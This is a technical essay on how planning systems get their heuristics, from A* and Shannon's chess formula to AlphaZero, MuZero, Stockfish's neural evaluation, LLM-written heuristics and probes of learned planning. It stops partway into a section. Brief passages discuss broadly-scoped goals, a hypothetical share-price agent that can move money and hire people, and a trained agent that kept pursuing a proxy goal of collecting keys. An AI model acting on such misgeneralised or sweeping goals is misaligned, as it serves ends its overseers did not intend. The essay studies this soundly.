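# Fixed and learned heuristics in planning and search, and what they mean for an agent's goals

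## What do search, heuristics and goals mean in a planning system?

A planning system is a program, such as a route finder or a chess program, that chooses what to do by working out where its possible actions would lead. There are usually far too many possible sequences of actions to check one by one, so a planner uses heuristics, which are rules or estimates that guide a search or a choice without guaranteeing the right answer. People wrote the heuristics in early programs by hand. Many newer systems get them from training, and some agents keep changing their own as they work. How a planner gets its heuristics may affect whether it can pursue a new goal it is given, and how much of the world it acts on in doing so. Several words in that sentence, especially "goal", have more than one meaning, and a small example helps to distinguish them.

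### A robot with a map

*Searching for Solutions*, a chapter of Poole and Mackworth's (2023) textbook on artificial intelligence, starts with the simplest case, in which an agent has a goal and a complete model of its world, faces no uncertainty, and searches the model for a sequence of actions before it acts. The section on *Informed (Heuristic) Search* uses a delivery map as an example. A robot at location A has to get to G. One-way roads, with their costs in parentheses, lead from A to B (2), C (3) and D (4), from B to E (2) and F (3), from F to D (2), from D to H (4) and from H to G (3). E is a dead end, and the roads beyond C don't matter.

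Each location is a *state*, and each road out of it is an *action*. The *transition model* predicts the result of an action. Here it is a lookup in the map and is always right, but a robot on ice would need a model that gives the probability of each result. A *goal test* checks whether a state counts as the goal. Many systems instead use a *reward*, a number received at each step, and try to maximize the total. On this map, the reward for taking a road can be minus its cost. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical framework for sequential decisions.

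*Search* means generating possible sequences of actions and comparing where they lead. Trying every sequence soon becomes impractical. As Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) explain in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, N decisions with K options each produce K^N sequences, so twenty decisions with three options each produce about 3.5 billion.

A heuristic function h(n) estimates the lowest cost of getting from each location n to the goal. On a road map, the straight-line distance can serve as this estimate. The textbook's estimates are 7 at A, 5 at B, 9 at C, 6 at D, 3 at E, 5 at F, 3 at H and 0 at G.

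A*, a standard search algorithm, ranks every unfinished route by its cost so far plus the estimated cost remaining. A–B scores 2 + 5 = 7, A–D scores 4 + 6 = 10 and A–C scores 3 + 9 = 12, so the search extends the route to B first. The next best option is E, with a score of 7, but it is a dead end. The estimate of 5 at B was misleading, since the true remaining cost is 12. The search tries F, returns to D, goes on to H and finishes with A–D–H–G at a cost of 11, without ever extending the route through C.

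A* still finds the best route despite these mistakes because the estimates are *admissible*, meaning that they never exceed the true remaining cost. Every partial route along the best route therefore scores 11 or less. A worse finished route scores its full cost, which is more than 11, so A* selects the best route first. The proof also requires road costs to stay above some positive minimum and the number of roads at each junction to be limited. Programmers usually find admissible estimates by solving an easier version of the problem. Straight-line distance, for example, is the shortest distance if the robot can ignore the roads.

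### Policies and values

A route covers one trip. A *policy* covers every state: it maps situations to actions, or to probabilities of actions, so a robot that somebody has knocked off its route still has something to do. The *value function* is the total future reward expected from a state under a given policy. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, writes it in a form that refers back to itself, the Bellman equation:

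$$V^{\pi}(s) = r_{\pi}(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p_{\pi}(s' \mid s)\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

- $s$ is the present state, and $s'$ is a state that may come next.
- $\pi$ is the policy, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the value of $s$ for an agent that follows it.
- $r_{\pi}(s)$ is the reward expected on the next step, averaged over the actions the policy might produce.
- $p_{\pi}(s' \mid s)$ is the probability that $s'$ comes next. It combines the policy's choice of action with the transition model.
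- $\sum_{s'}$ adds up the values of all possible next states, each weighted by its probability.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks the weight of later rewards.

On the map, with $\gamma$ set to 1, the value of G is 0 because the trip ends there. Under the policy that follows the best route, H has a value of −3, D has −4 − 3 = −7 and A has −4 − 7 = −11. If the policy changes only at A, the robot might toss a coin to choose between D and B, and from B take the only way through. The expected reward on the next step is then −3, the average of −4 and −2, and the expected value after that step is −9.5, the average of −7 and −12. The value of A drops to −12.5, although the roads haven't changed.

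The heuristic h estimates the value of a state under the best policy, with the sign reversed. A learned approximation of the value function can therefore serve as a heuristic. In games, a heuristic that assigns a number to how good a position is is usually called an *evaluation function*. Search procedures such as minimax and Monte Carlo tree search commonly use one when they cannot follow a line of play to its end.

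### Three questions behind "fixed or learned"

The contrast between fixed and learned heuristics conflates three questions: who wrote the heuristic, how the search procedure came about, and whether the heuristic serves only one goal. A system can have almost any combination of answers.

Heuristics differ in who or what produces them. People write a *fixed heuristic*, such as straight-line distance, and it does not change with the system's experience. Training produces a *learned heuristic*, which engineers usually freeze before the system goes into use. A *self-revised heuristic* is one that the agent itself changes as it works. Whether a heuristic counts as learned or self-revised can depend on when the learning stops. Jensen describes an agent that updates its value estimates as it walks on a small grid with a cliff along one edge. After each step, it shifts its estimate for the square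 it has just left toward the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the square it has reached. While the updates run, the agent revises its own heuristic, but only in a limited sense, because a programmer chose the update rule and the agent cannot change it. Once the updates stop, the same table of numbers is an ordinary learned heuristic.

*Self-modification* is the broader term and covers an agent's changes to its own heuristics, code, learning procedure or goals. *Metareasoning* means deciding which computations to carry out and when to stop thinking and act. An agent can do this without modifying itself.

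A planning system's search procedure can be written by people or learned by a neural network. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives the example of an agent called PlaNet, which learns a representation of the present state, a transition model and a model of reward. People wrote the loop that generates many action sequences, predicts where each would lead, adds up the predicted reward and refines the sequences accordingly. This is *programmed search* because people wrote the procedure and it runs outside any neural network, even though training supplied the predictions and the scores. In *internal planning*, a network has learned to look ahead in its own activations or written reasoning. Ngo and colleagues argue that a single network could do this with outcomes, predictions and plans all implicit in its weights and activations, but they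 left open how far the networks of the time did so.

Some heuristics work for only one goal. The list of estimates for the delivery map is only good for G, whereas straight-line distance takes the destination as an input and so works for any destination. If the robot now has to reach H, the list still gives 6 for D, although D is only 4 away from H. Because this estimate is too high, A* is no longer guaranteed to find a cheapest route, though it still does on this small map. The textbook's code for a related method, branch and bound, takes the goal test and the heuristic as separate inputs and does not check that they match.

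Whether a heuristic was written by hand or learned also does not determine whether it can be reused for a different goal. A programmer who gives a queen nine points and a rook five has written a fixed heuristic, but it is useless for a player who wants to lose. Training can produce something reusable. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe the *successor representation*, which stores predictions of how often an agent will visit each later state. The agent combines these predictions with a reward function when it makes a decision, so they remain at least partly useful when the rewards change.

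| Heuristic | Who wrote it | Search procedure | Use after a change of goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance in a route planner | People | Programmed | Yes, with the new destination in the formula |
| Hand-written chess evaluation | People | Programmed | No |
| PlaNet's reward model | Training | Programmed | No, though its transition model may carry over |
| Successor representation | Training | Little or no step-by-step search | In part |

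### Goal flexibility and goal scope

*Goal flexibility* is how well a system pursues a newly given goal without retraining. *Goal scope* is how much of the world and the future a system's goal and available actions cover. The idea of scope comes from Ngo and colleagues, who worry about broadly-scoped goals, which apply to "long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks, or unprecedented situations". The phrase "wide ranges of tasks" comes close to describing flexibility, which is worth keeping separate from scope.

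A route planner has high goal flexibility but narrow scope. The user can enter any destination with a few keystrokes, but the goal is always a place on the map and the actions are always roads on the map. By contrast, an agent might have the fixed aim of raising one company's share price and be able to send messages, hire people and move money. It would have no goal flexibility but enormous scope. A chess program with a hand-written evaluation is low on both, and an assistant that takes instructions and has full access to a computer is fairly high on both.

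Scope has several sources, some of which appear in the formalism. One is the discount factor, $\gamma$. When $\gamma$ = 0.9, a reward fifty steps away counts for about 0.5% as much as an immediate one, while at 0.99 it counts for about 60% as much. Another is the list of actions, since a route planner that could also switch the traffic lights would have a larger scope with the same destination.

*AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) lists scale and flexibility among the separate traits of a goal-directed agent. Scale there is close to goal scope, but flexibility means adapting plans as circumstances change, which is different from goal flexibility. A satellite navigator shows Ngo's kind of flexibility when it reroutes a driver around a traffic jam, and goal flexibility when the driver enters a new address. The share-price agent could be very good at adapting its plans and still have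 a fixed goal.

The route planner can also be described as having a single permanent goal, which is to find the lowest-cost route to whatever destination it receives. Ngo and colleagues similarly describe instruction-following as one broad goal that a model might learn. Their example is InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that was trained to follow instructions in English and then followed them in French too. A system described this way may be very flexible about which tasks it takes on, while its goal of carrying them out stays quite rigid. Goal flexibility, as defined here, refers to flexibility about the tasks.

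### Goals in the code, in the input and in the behaviour

A programmer can write a goal into the code, such as a test for checkmate, or a user can supply one as input, such as a destination or a sentence. In both cases, anyone with access to the program can look up the goal.

Training complicates this because the reward function sits in the training code, and the finished network may run without it. Ngo (2020) distinguishes an agent's *design objectives*, which it was built or selected to do well at, from the goals the agent itself has. The essay gives AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, as one probable example of an agent that does well at its design objective without understanding it at all.

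If a network has no readable goal, an observer has to infer one from its behaviour, and several goals may fit the same behaviour. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment that rewarded an agent for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. In training there were more boxes than keys, so it made sense to collect every key, and "open boxes" and "collect keys" were both good descriptions of the agent's goal. When the agent was tested with more keys than boxes, it kept collecting keys it could not use.

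In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran into a similar ambiguity with a goal they had supplied themselves. They gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid, told it to reach a marked square, and compared its moves with optimal moves computed by A*. The share of optimal moves fell as the grids grew larger and the walls denser. This decline may reflect poor navigation as easily as weak commitment to the goal. In another test, they placed a useless key on the grid. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward it. These figures could equally reflect a minor goal of collecting keys or a mistaken assumption that a key must open something.

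Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Part of the difficulty is deciding how precisely to state a goal. A tennis player may be trying to win, to win by some margin, or to win within a certain time. Their conclusion seems too strong for a route planner, whose destination anyone can read, but it is more convincing for trained networks. Arghal and colleagues note that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent acts optimally, sees everything and generalises perfectly, and if the observer can design the tests. They doubt that language-model agents meet those conditions. A goal inferred from behaviour is therefore best treated as a hypothesis, supported only in the range of situations where someone has tested it.

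A planner's heuristics can come from programmers, from training or from the agent's own revisions. Its search can come from programmers or from training. How far do these sources determine which new goals the planner can take on, and how much of the world it will act on to reach them?

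## How do game programs search, and what changes when their heuristics are learned?

Unlike the robot on the delivery map, a chess player has an opponent, so a plan that depends on the opponent's cooperation is useless. A game program therefore searches a tree in which two players take turns and want opposite results.

### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Suppose a program can move Left or Right, and the opponent has two replies to each. The positions after Left are worth 3 and 5 to the program, and the positions after Right are worth 2 and 9. If the program plays Right, the opponent will choose the reply that leads to the 2. *Minimax* gives every position the value it has when both sides play their best moves. Left is worth min(3, 5) = 3 and Right is worth min(2, 9) = 2, so the program plays Left. On a deeper tree, the program works from the bottom up, taking the minimum wherever the opponent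 moves and the maximum wherever the program moves.

*Alpha-beta pruning* reaches the same answer with less work. The search looks at Left first and finds it is worth 3. It then looks at the first reply to Right, which is worth 2. Right can't be worth more than 2, whatever the other reply leads to, so the search drops Right without examining the 9. In general, alpha is the score the program can already guarantee and beta is the score the opponent can hold it to, and the search abandons a branch once beta falls to alpha or below. Here alpha is 3 and beta under Right is 2.

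The saving depends on the order in which the search tries moves. If it starts with Right, it has to look at all four positions. In a game with 30 moves in each position, a search four plies deep (a *ply* is one move by one player) has 810,000 final positions. With perfect ordering, alpha-beta examines about 1,800 of them, and it can look about twice as far ahead as plain minimax for the same amount of work.

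Chess programs therefore contain heuristics just for ordering moves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes those in the 2016 version of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess engine. Stockfish ran a shallow search first to order the moves for a deeper one. It also tried promising captures early, along with "killer" moves, which had recently cut off a search at the same depth elsewhere in the tree. A bad ordering slows the search but can't change alpha-beta's answer at a given depth. Some of Stockfish's other shortcuts could change it. Null-move pruning, for example, assumes that some real move is better than passing, which is false in the rare positions where every move does harm.

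### A formula for judging positions

A search can seldom reach the end of a game. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, estimated that a typical game offers about 10^120 possible lines of play, which a machine checking a million a second would need more than 10^90 years to go through. His program would instead look a few moves ahead and apply an evaluation function to the positions it reached:

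$$f = 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3\,(\Delta B + \Delta N) + \Delta P - 0.5\,(\Delta D + \Delta S + \Delta I) + 0.1\,\Delta M$$

- $\Delta$ stands for White's number minus Black's.
- $K, Q, R, B, N, P$ count kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns.
- $D, S, I$ count doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are all weaknesses.
- $M$ counts legal moves.

If White has a rook where Black has a knight, but White has four fewer legal moves, the formula gives 5 − 3 − 0.4 = 1.6. Shannon called the 0.5 and the 0.1 rough estimates. He gave the king a value of 200 to account for checkmate, and any number larger than all the other terms together would have worked.

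The formula misjudges positions in the middle of an exchange. When White takes a queen, White counts as nine points ahead until Black takes one back. Shannon proposed following such lines until the position was quiet and only then evaluating it. Stockfish still did this in 2016, and its evaluation was still a weighted sum, though with many more features, such as king safety and trapped pieces. The weights came from a mixture of manual and automatic tuning, so even the "handcrafted" evaluation of that period was partly fitted.

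A* scores a route that has reached location $n$ as $f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$, the cost so far plus the estimated cost of the rest. It always finds a shortest path if $h$ is admissible, meaning that it is never too high. A single estimate that is too high can make A* return a longer route. Suppose a robot can reach its goal through X, at a cost of 2 + 2 = 4, or through Y, at a cost of 3 + 3 = 6. If the estimate at X is 5 instead of the true 2, the route through X scores 7. The route through Y, with a correct estimate, scores 6, so A* finishes it first and returns it. This couldn't happen if the estimate at X were 2 or less. Shannon's formula for evaluating chess positions doesn't offer this kind of guarantee, because it can be too high or too low by an unknown amount, so a chess program relies on searching deeply enough for the errors to matter less.

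### Samuel's checkers program

A game program can keep the same kind of search but learn its evaluation. Arthur Samuel took this approach in the 1950s with a checkers program for the IBM 704, which he described in 1959. It looked ahead with minimax, usually for at least three plies and for as many as twenty when pieces were being exchanged. Like Shannon's, its evaluation was a weighted sum. Samuel supplied 38 possible terms, and the program chose which 16 to use at any time and how to weight them.

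The program learned partly by playing against itself, as two players called Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights during a game, while Beta kept its weights fixed. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's formula. If Alpha lost too often (usually three times), the program set the weight of Alpha's leading term to zero, a drastic change meant to get it out of a dead end.

Samuel's program Alpha could check its evaluation only against the evaluation itself, so Samuel used look-ahead. He reasoned that the further ahead the program searched before scoring a position, the less the score mattered and the cruder it could be. After each move, the program compared the score it had given the earlier position with the score that look-ahead now produced. If the new score was higher, the terms that had counted in the position's favour tended to gain weight. Samuel wanted a position's score without look-ahead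 to match the score at the end of the most likely line of play.

After eight to ten hours of play, a program of this kind could beat the person who wrote it. Samuel later replaced the weighted sum with lookup tables and made full use of alpha-beta pruning (*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*), but the best human players could still beat the program.

Samuel did not let the program change one term of its original evaluation, the advantage in pieces. If that term's sign were reversed, the program would play give-away checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and learning would only make it better at that. He wrote that the sign was "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task".

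### Monte Carlo tree search

For the board game Go, the hand-written approach never got very far. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, no scientist managed to find successful heuristics for it. *Monte Carlo tree search* offered a way to do without an evaluation function. In its basic form, the program repeats four steps thousands of times:

1. Starting from the present position, it follows the most promising moves down the part of the tree it has already built.
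2. When it reaches the edge, it adds a new position.
3. From there it plays random moves to the end of the game, which is called a *playout*.
4. It adds the result to the running average of every move along the path.

"Most promising" needs a definition, since a move with a poor average may only have been unlucky. Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed the usual one, UCT, in 2006. At each position $s$ the program picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

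$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average result of the move so far, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the program has tried it, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the position and $c$ is a constant that sets how much to explore. For example, suppose a position has two legal moves and $c$ = 1, and the first move has won 6 of 10 tries and the second 1 of 2. The first scores 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10 and the second 0.50 + 1.11 = 1.61, so the program tries the second next, although its average is lower. UCT is a fairly simple rule for allocating computation, and metareasoning researchers have looked for better ones.

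If the opponent's replies were random, the program would choose the wrong move on the small tree above, because Left would average 4 and Right 5.5. UCT avoids this by also choosing the opponent's replies, with the scores reversed. As the visits add up, nearly all of those under Right go to the reply worth 2, so Right's average falls toward 2. With unlimited simulations, the averages converge to the minimax values.

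Random playouts worked much less well in chess. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that chess programs using traditional Monte Carlo tree search were far weaker than alpha-beta programs.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, kept the tree search and replaced the playouts. Its neural network takes a position and returns two things. One is a policy, which gives each move a probability $P(s,a)$. The other is a value $v$, which estimates the result of the game. When the search adds a new position, it uses $v$ in place of a playout, and the policy determines where it looks next. The rule for choosing a move becomes

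$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $N(s)$ now counts the tries of all the moves from $s$. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the details: $c$ starts at 1.25 and rises slowly as visits accumulate. In the example with two moves, suppose the policy gives the first move a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1. The first now scores 0.60 + 0.35 = 0.95 and the second 0.50 + 0.14 = 0.64. Under UCT the neglected move got the next try. Here it doesn't, because the network rates it as unlikely to be any good.

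This makes the search very selective. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish. In 100 games between them at one minute a move, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72. It also beat Elmo, the champion program at shogi (Japanese chess), by 90 games to 8 with 2 draws. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a neural network because its errors tend to cancel out over many positions, while minimax can carry the worst error through to the choice of move.

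AlphaZero learned by playing against itself from random starting weights, with no human games. Before each move it ran 800 simulations. Suppose there are three legal moves and the simulations try them 600, 150 and 50 times. These visit counts, divided by 800, give the *search policy* π = (0.75, 0.19, 0.06). The program picks its move at random with these probabilities and also keeps them as a training target. When the game ends, the rules supply the result $z$, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

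$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalizes a wrong prediction of the result. If the network gives the position a value of 0.2 and the player to move wins, the term is 0.64. The second term penalizes a policy $p$ that differs from the visit counts. If the network proposes the three moves with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, this term is 0.96, compared with a minimum of 0.70 for a perfect match. The last term discourages large weights, and its $c$ is a different constant from the one in the search rule.

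AlphaZero's search usually chooses better moves than its network does alone, so training the network to match how often the search visited each move improves the network, and a better network improves the next search. Samuel's checkers program also trained its quick evaluation of a position to match a slower one based on look-ahead. AlphaZero applies this method to its choice of moves, and it trains its position values on the actual results of games. Training the chess version took nine hours and 44 million games on thousands of specialized processors.

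The method was general, but each trained program was not. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the three games.

### MuZero and a learned transition model

AlphaZero's search still uses the rules of the game to determine which moves are legal, what position each move leads to, and when the game is over and who has won. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, searches with a learned transition model instead. One network function turns the present observation, such as a board or a video-game screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and an imagined action and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward. A third returns the policy and the value for a hidden state. The tree search is otherwise much like AlphaZero's. MuZero receives a list of legal moves only for the actual position, and its search can continue past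 the end of a game, where the network has to learn to keep predicting the same result.

Training unrolls this model five steps along a sequence of moves the program played and compares its predictions with what happened. The policy target is again the visit counts. In board games, the value target is the final result. In Atari video games, where points arrive throughout play, the value target is the discounted reward over the next $n$ steps plus the search's estimate for the position after that.

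Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero, which was not given the rules, matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and did slightly better in Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was about twenty times that of human testers and a little above that of the best earlier program, which did no search. MuZero trained with about 0.1 seconds of search per move in Go, but it still played about as well as AlphaZero, which searched with a perfect model, when both had up to 10 seconds. In Atari, extra search stopped helping at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate there.

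MuZero's hidden state only has to contain what helps to predict rewards, values and good moves, so it may leave out details of the board that never affect the score. The goal of the game therefore influences even the transition model, whereas AlphaZero's transition model did not depend on the goal.

### Stockfish takes on a neural network

AlphaZero changed the search and the evaluation together, so its win over Stockfish couldn't show which change mattered. Stockfish's developers later changed the evaluation but kept alpha-beta search, which makes it easier to see the effect of the evaluation separately.

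Stockfish's developers added a neural evaluation called NNUE, which came from shogi programs, on 6 August 2020. A typical chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update part of the calculation and skip the rest, which makes it fast enough for an ordinary processor. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that alpha-beta search could use the number from either the network or the handcrafted formula. In a test of 60,000 games, the version with the network was about 93 points stronger on the Elo rating scale, which corresponds to scoring 63% against the older version. The network took longer to compute than the formula, but its better judgement of each position more than made up for the slower search. SamCopeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, put the new version's speed at more than 50 million positions a second,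 about half the usual rate.

Stockfish kept its handcrafted formula for a while. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, an article from a chess-programming wiki, a patch later that August used the network when material was fairly balanced and the old formula when it wasn't, which saved time and gained about 20 points. Stockfish 12 was the first release to use the network by default. For Stockfish 14, in 2021, the developers trained the network on billions of positions that Stockfish had evaluated and billions more from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. They removed the handcrafted evaluation in version 16.1, in 2024. That version also added a second, smaller network for positions that are easy to judge, a role similar to the one the old formula had filled.

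Stockfish 19, released in 2026, dropped the small network again. Its developers trained the main one on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored with a strong Leela network, and measured a gain of up to 44 points over version 18. They report that Stockfish consistently finishes first in engine championships. People still choose the network's inputs, and a new set describing pairs of pawns accounts for part of the improvement.

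The strongest chess engine thus combines hand-written and learned parts. Its search builds on methods from the 1950s, with many hand-written rules about what to skip, and its evaluation function was trained on positions scored by a network like AlphaZero's. AlphaZero is also a mixture, since people wrote its tree search. Classical and learned engines therefore differ in how many of their parts came from training.

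### Heuristics written by language models

Training usually produces a heuristic as numbers that nobody can read, but a language model can write one as ordinary code. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tried this in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*. In classical planning, the result of every action is certain and the planner can see the whole state. A *domain* is a family of such problems with the same kinds of action. In Blocksworld, for example, each task is to rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

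Researchers gave a language model the description of a domain, two sample tasks, some example heuristics for other domains and a list of common mistakes, and asked it for a heuristic in Python. They made the same request 25 times, ran each result on 99 training tasks, and kept the heuristic that solved the most as the fixed heuristic for that domain. They then used it on new tasks in a standard *greedy best-first search*, which always extends the state with the lowest $h$ and ignores the cost so far. This search doesn't guarantee a short plan, so the heuristic is allowed to overestimate.

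The test had 720 tasks, 90 in each of eight domains, and many were much bigger than the training tasks. The largest Blocksworld task had 29 blocks in training and 488 in the test. The planner solved 373 tasks with heuristics from DeepSeek R1, a model released in early 2025, and 243 with the standard FF heuristic. FF works in any domain because it computes its estimates from the stated goal and the list of actions.

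| Heuristic | Planner | Tasks solved, out of 720 |
|---|---|---|
| None (blind search) | Python | 120 |
| FF | Python | 243 |
| FF | C++ | 295 |
| Best traditional heuristic tested | C++ | 324 |
| Best earlier learned heuristic | C++ | 371 |
| Written by DeepSeek R1 | Python | 373 |

The C++ planner is much faster, so the result in the last row is more impressive than it looks. The comparison with FF is less even, because FF isn't trained on a domain beforehand. The earlier learned heuristic was, so it is a fairer comparison, and there the result was close to a tie. The gains also varied by domain. In the Spanner domain, an agent walks down a one-way corridor and has to pick up enough spanners on the way to tighten the nuts at the end. R1's heuristic solved 70 of the 90 tasks, while every traditional heuristic solved 30, no better than blind search. R1's heuristic adds a large penalty for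 any nut without a spanner, which probably keeps the search out of dead ends. In the Floortile domain, it solved only 4 tasks, compared with 10 for FF in the same planner. A smaller model trained to imitate R1 solved 214 tasks overall, fewer than FF, and 64.5% of its heuristics crashed on every training task.

People can read these heuristics. For each block named in the goal that is out of place, the Blocksworld heuristic adds 1, plus 2 for each block on top of it. A bad heuristic wastes time but can't produce an invalid plan, because the search still applies the real actions and checks the real goal. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) describes a similar system in which the model writes its heuristic in Rust, and the planner then runs without calling the model again.

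These heuristics are neither clearly fixed nor clearly learned. A model with general training, rather than a person, wrote the code, and no training run on Blocksworld set its numbers. The code was chosen in a short competition and from then on was as fixed as Shannon's heuristics.

### Where the goal sits

In all of these designs people wrote the search, but the goal can be in several places, often in more than one at once.

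| Design | Source of the heuristic | Where the goal sits |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax with Shannon's formula | People | The scores for finished games and the evaluation weights, including the 200 for the king |
| Samuel's checkers program | People chose the possible terms, and self-play set most weights | The test for a player who can't move, the fixed piece term and the learned weights |
| Stockfish 19 | Training | The scores for checkmate and draws, and the evaluation network |
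| AlphaZero | Training | The scores for finished games, the value network and the policy network |
| MuZero | Training | The value, policy and reward predictions, and to some extent the transition model |
| Planner with R1's heuristics | A language model | The task file, which supplies the goal to both the search and the heuristic |

The scores for finished games, or *terminal scores*, define the goal exactly, but they directly affect a choice only when the search reaches the end of a game. Until then, the evaluation determines what the program plays for. If Shannon's program were given terminal scores that rewarded losing but kept the same weights, it would still try to win pieces until its search could reach the end of the game.

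A learned evaluation represents the goal less directly. AlphaZero's value network has weights that predict the results of games won by checkmate, but it contains no statement that checkmate wins. Stockfish 19's network is one step further removed from the goal. Leela's network learned to predict the results of its training games, which were scored by the rules of chess, and Stockfish's network learned from Leela's.

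The policy network is easy to overlook because it proposes moves and doesn't judge positions. Suppose engineers wanted a trained AlphaZero to lose, and reversed both its terminal scores and the output of its value network. The policy would still propose the moves that used to win. If it gave a losing move a probability of one in a thousand, then after 800 simulations that move, still untried, would score less than 0.04 on a scale where a certain win counts as 1. The search would try it only if every other move scored lower still. With enough simulations the search would eventually try the move, but at normal playing speed the policy would keep directing it toward moves that served the old goal.

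The policy can store much of what the search found during training. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero still played Atari games well with a single simulation per move, which means following the policy with no look-ahead by the programmed search. Other researchers have examined the inside of Leela's network to investigate whether a network used this way only recalls good moves or does some look-ahead of its own.

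## Can a neural network learn to plan without a search program?

Chess networks can also play well without a programmed search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero's policy network without the tree search that normally generates and compares continuations. The network chooses each move after a single pass through its layers and reaches a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

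One explanation is that the network has learned a huge number of rules about patterns. For example, a knight that attacks two pieces at once is usually well placed, and a network can learn to recognize that pattern without working out what happens next. The other explanation is internal planning, in which the network represents possible future moves and uses them to choose the present one. Jenner and colleagues note that networks of this type tend to add up the results of many shallow computations and improve their answer a little at each layer, which is a reason to expect pattern rules. A reason to expect planning is that look-ahead is useful in chess, and training tends to strengthen whatever is useful.

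### What would count as evidence

A network could play well by planning or by learning enough good rules, so strong play alone doesn't show that it plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. This definition does not require a separate transition model like MuZero's.

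Researchers can look for plans with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict something from a network's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing an input. If a simple probe can read a future move from the activations, and an equally simple probe can't read it from the raw board, the network has probably computed that move. The network may still not use it, so researchers also change the activations that seem to hold the plan and check whether the behaviour changes to match. They can also test whether extra thinking time improves the network's moves. A search can use that time to look further or correct a mistake, while a fixed set of rules gains little from going over the same position again.

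### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The agent can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The levels in these experiments have an 8-by-8 playable area, four boxes and four targets.

In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network for such problems. The version that later researchers studied has three layers. Each layer's memory is a grid that matches the board, with 32 numbers for every square. Before each move, the network runs through its layers three times, and the memory carries over to the next move. In training, it received rewards for putting boxes on targets and for finishing a level, and a small penalty for every step. Nobody gave it a transition model or a search procedure, but it rivalled MuZero at Sokoban. *Path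 Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network's solve rate rises by 4.7% when it processes the opening position ten times before acting.

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. Each probe was given only the 32 numbers for one square, so it had 32 × 5 = 160 weights, far too few to solve Sokoban by itself. These probes did much better than probes given the raw board. When their predictions were drawn as arrows, they formed paths from boxes to targets, occasionally with an arrow missing.

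The paths changed as the network ran. In some levels the arrows first traced an obvious route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers, the probes' predictions of its later moves became steadily more accurate. During training, the agent began to benefit from extra time at about the same point that its plans became readable to the probes.

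To test whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues edited them:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

- $g_{x,y}$ is the list of 32 activations for the square at $(x,y)$, and $g'_{x,y}$ is the edited list.
- $w_k$ is the probe's list of weights for answer $k$, such as "down" or "never".

The researchers built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added "never" along the short route and a direction at the start of the long one, then left the network to fill in the rest. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level the long way. Edits to the agent's own path succeeded in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% for random edits of similar size. Edits to a box's path were less reliable, succeeding 81% of the time in the last layer (4% for random edits) but only 56% in the first (32% for random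 edits).

### How the network builds a route

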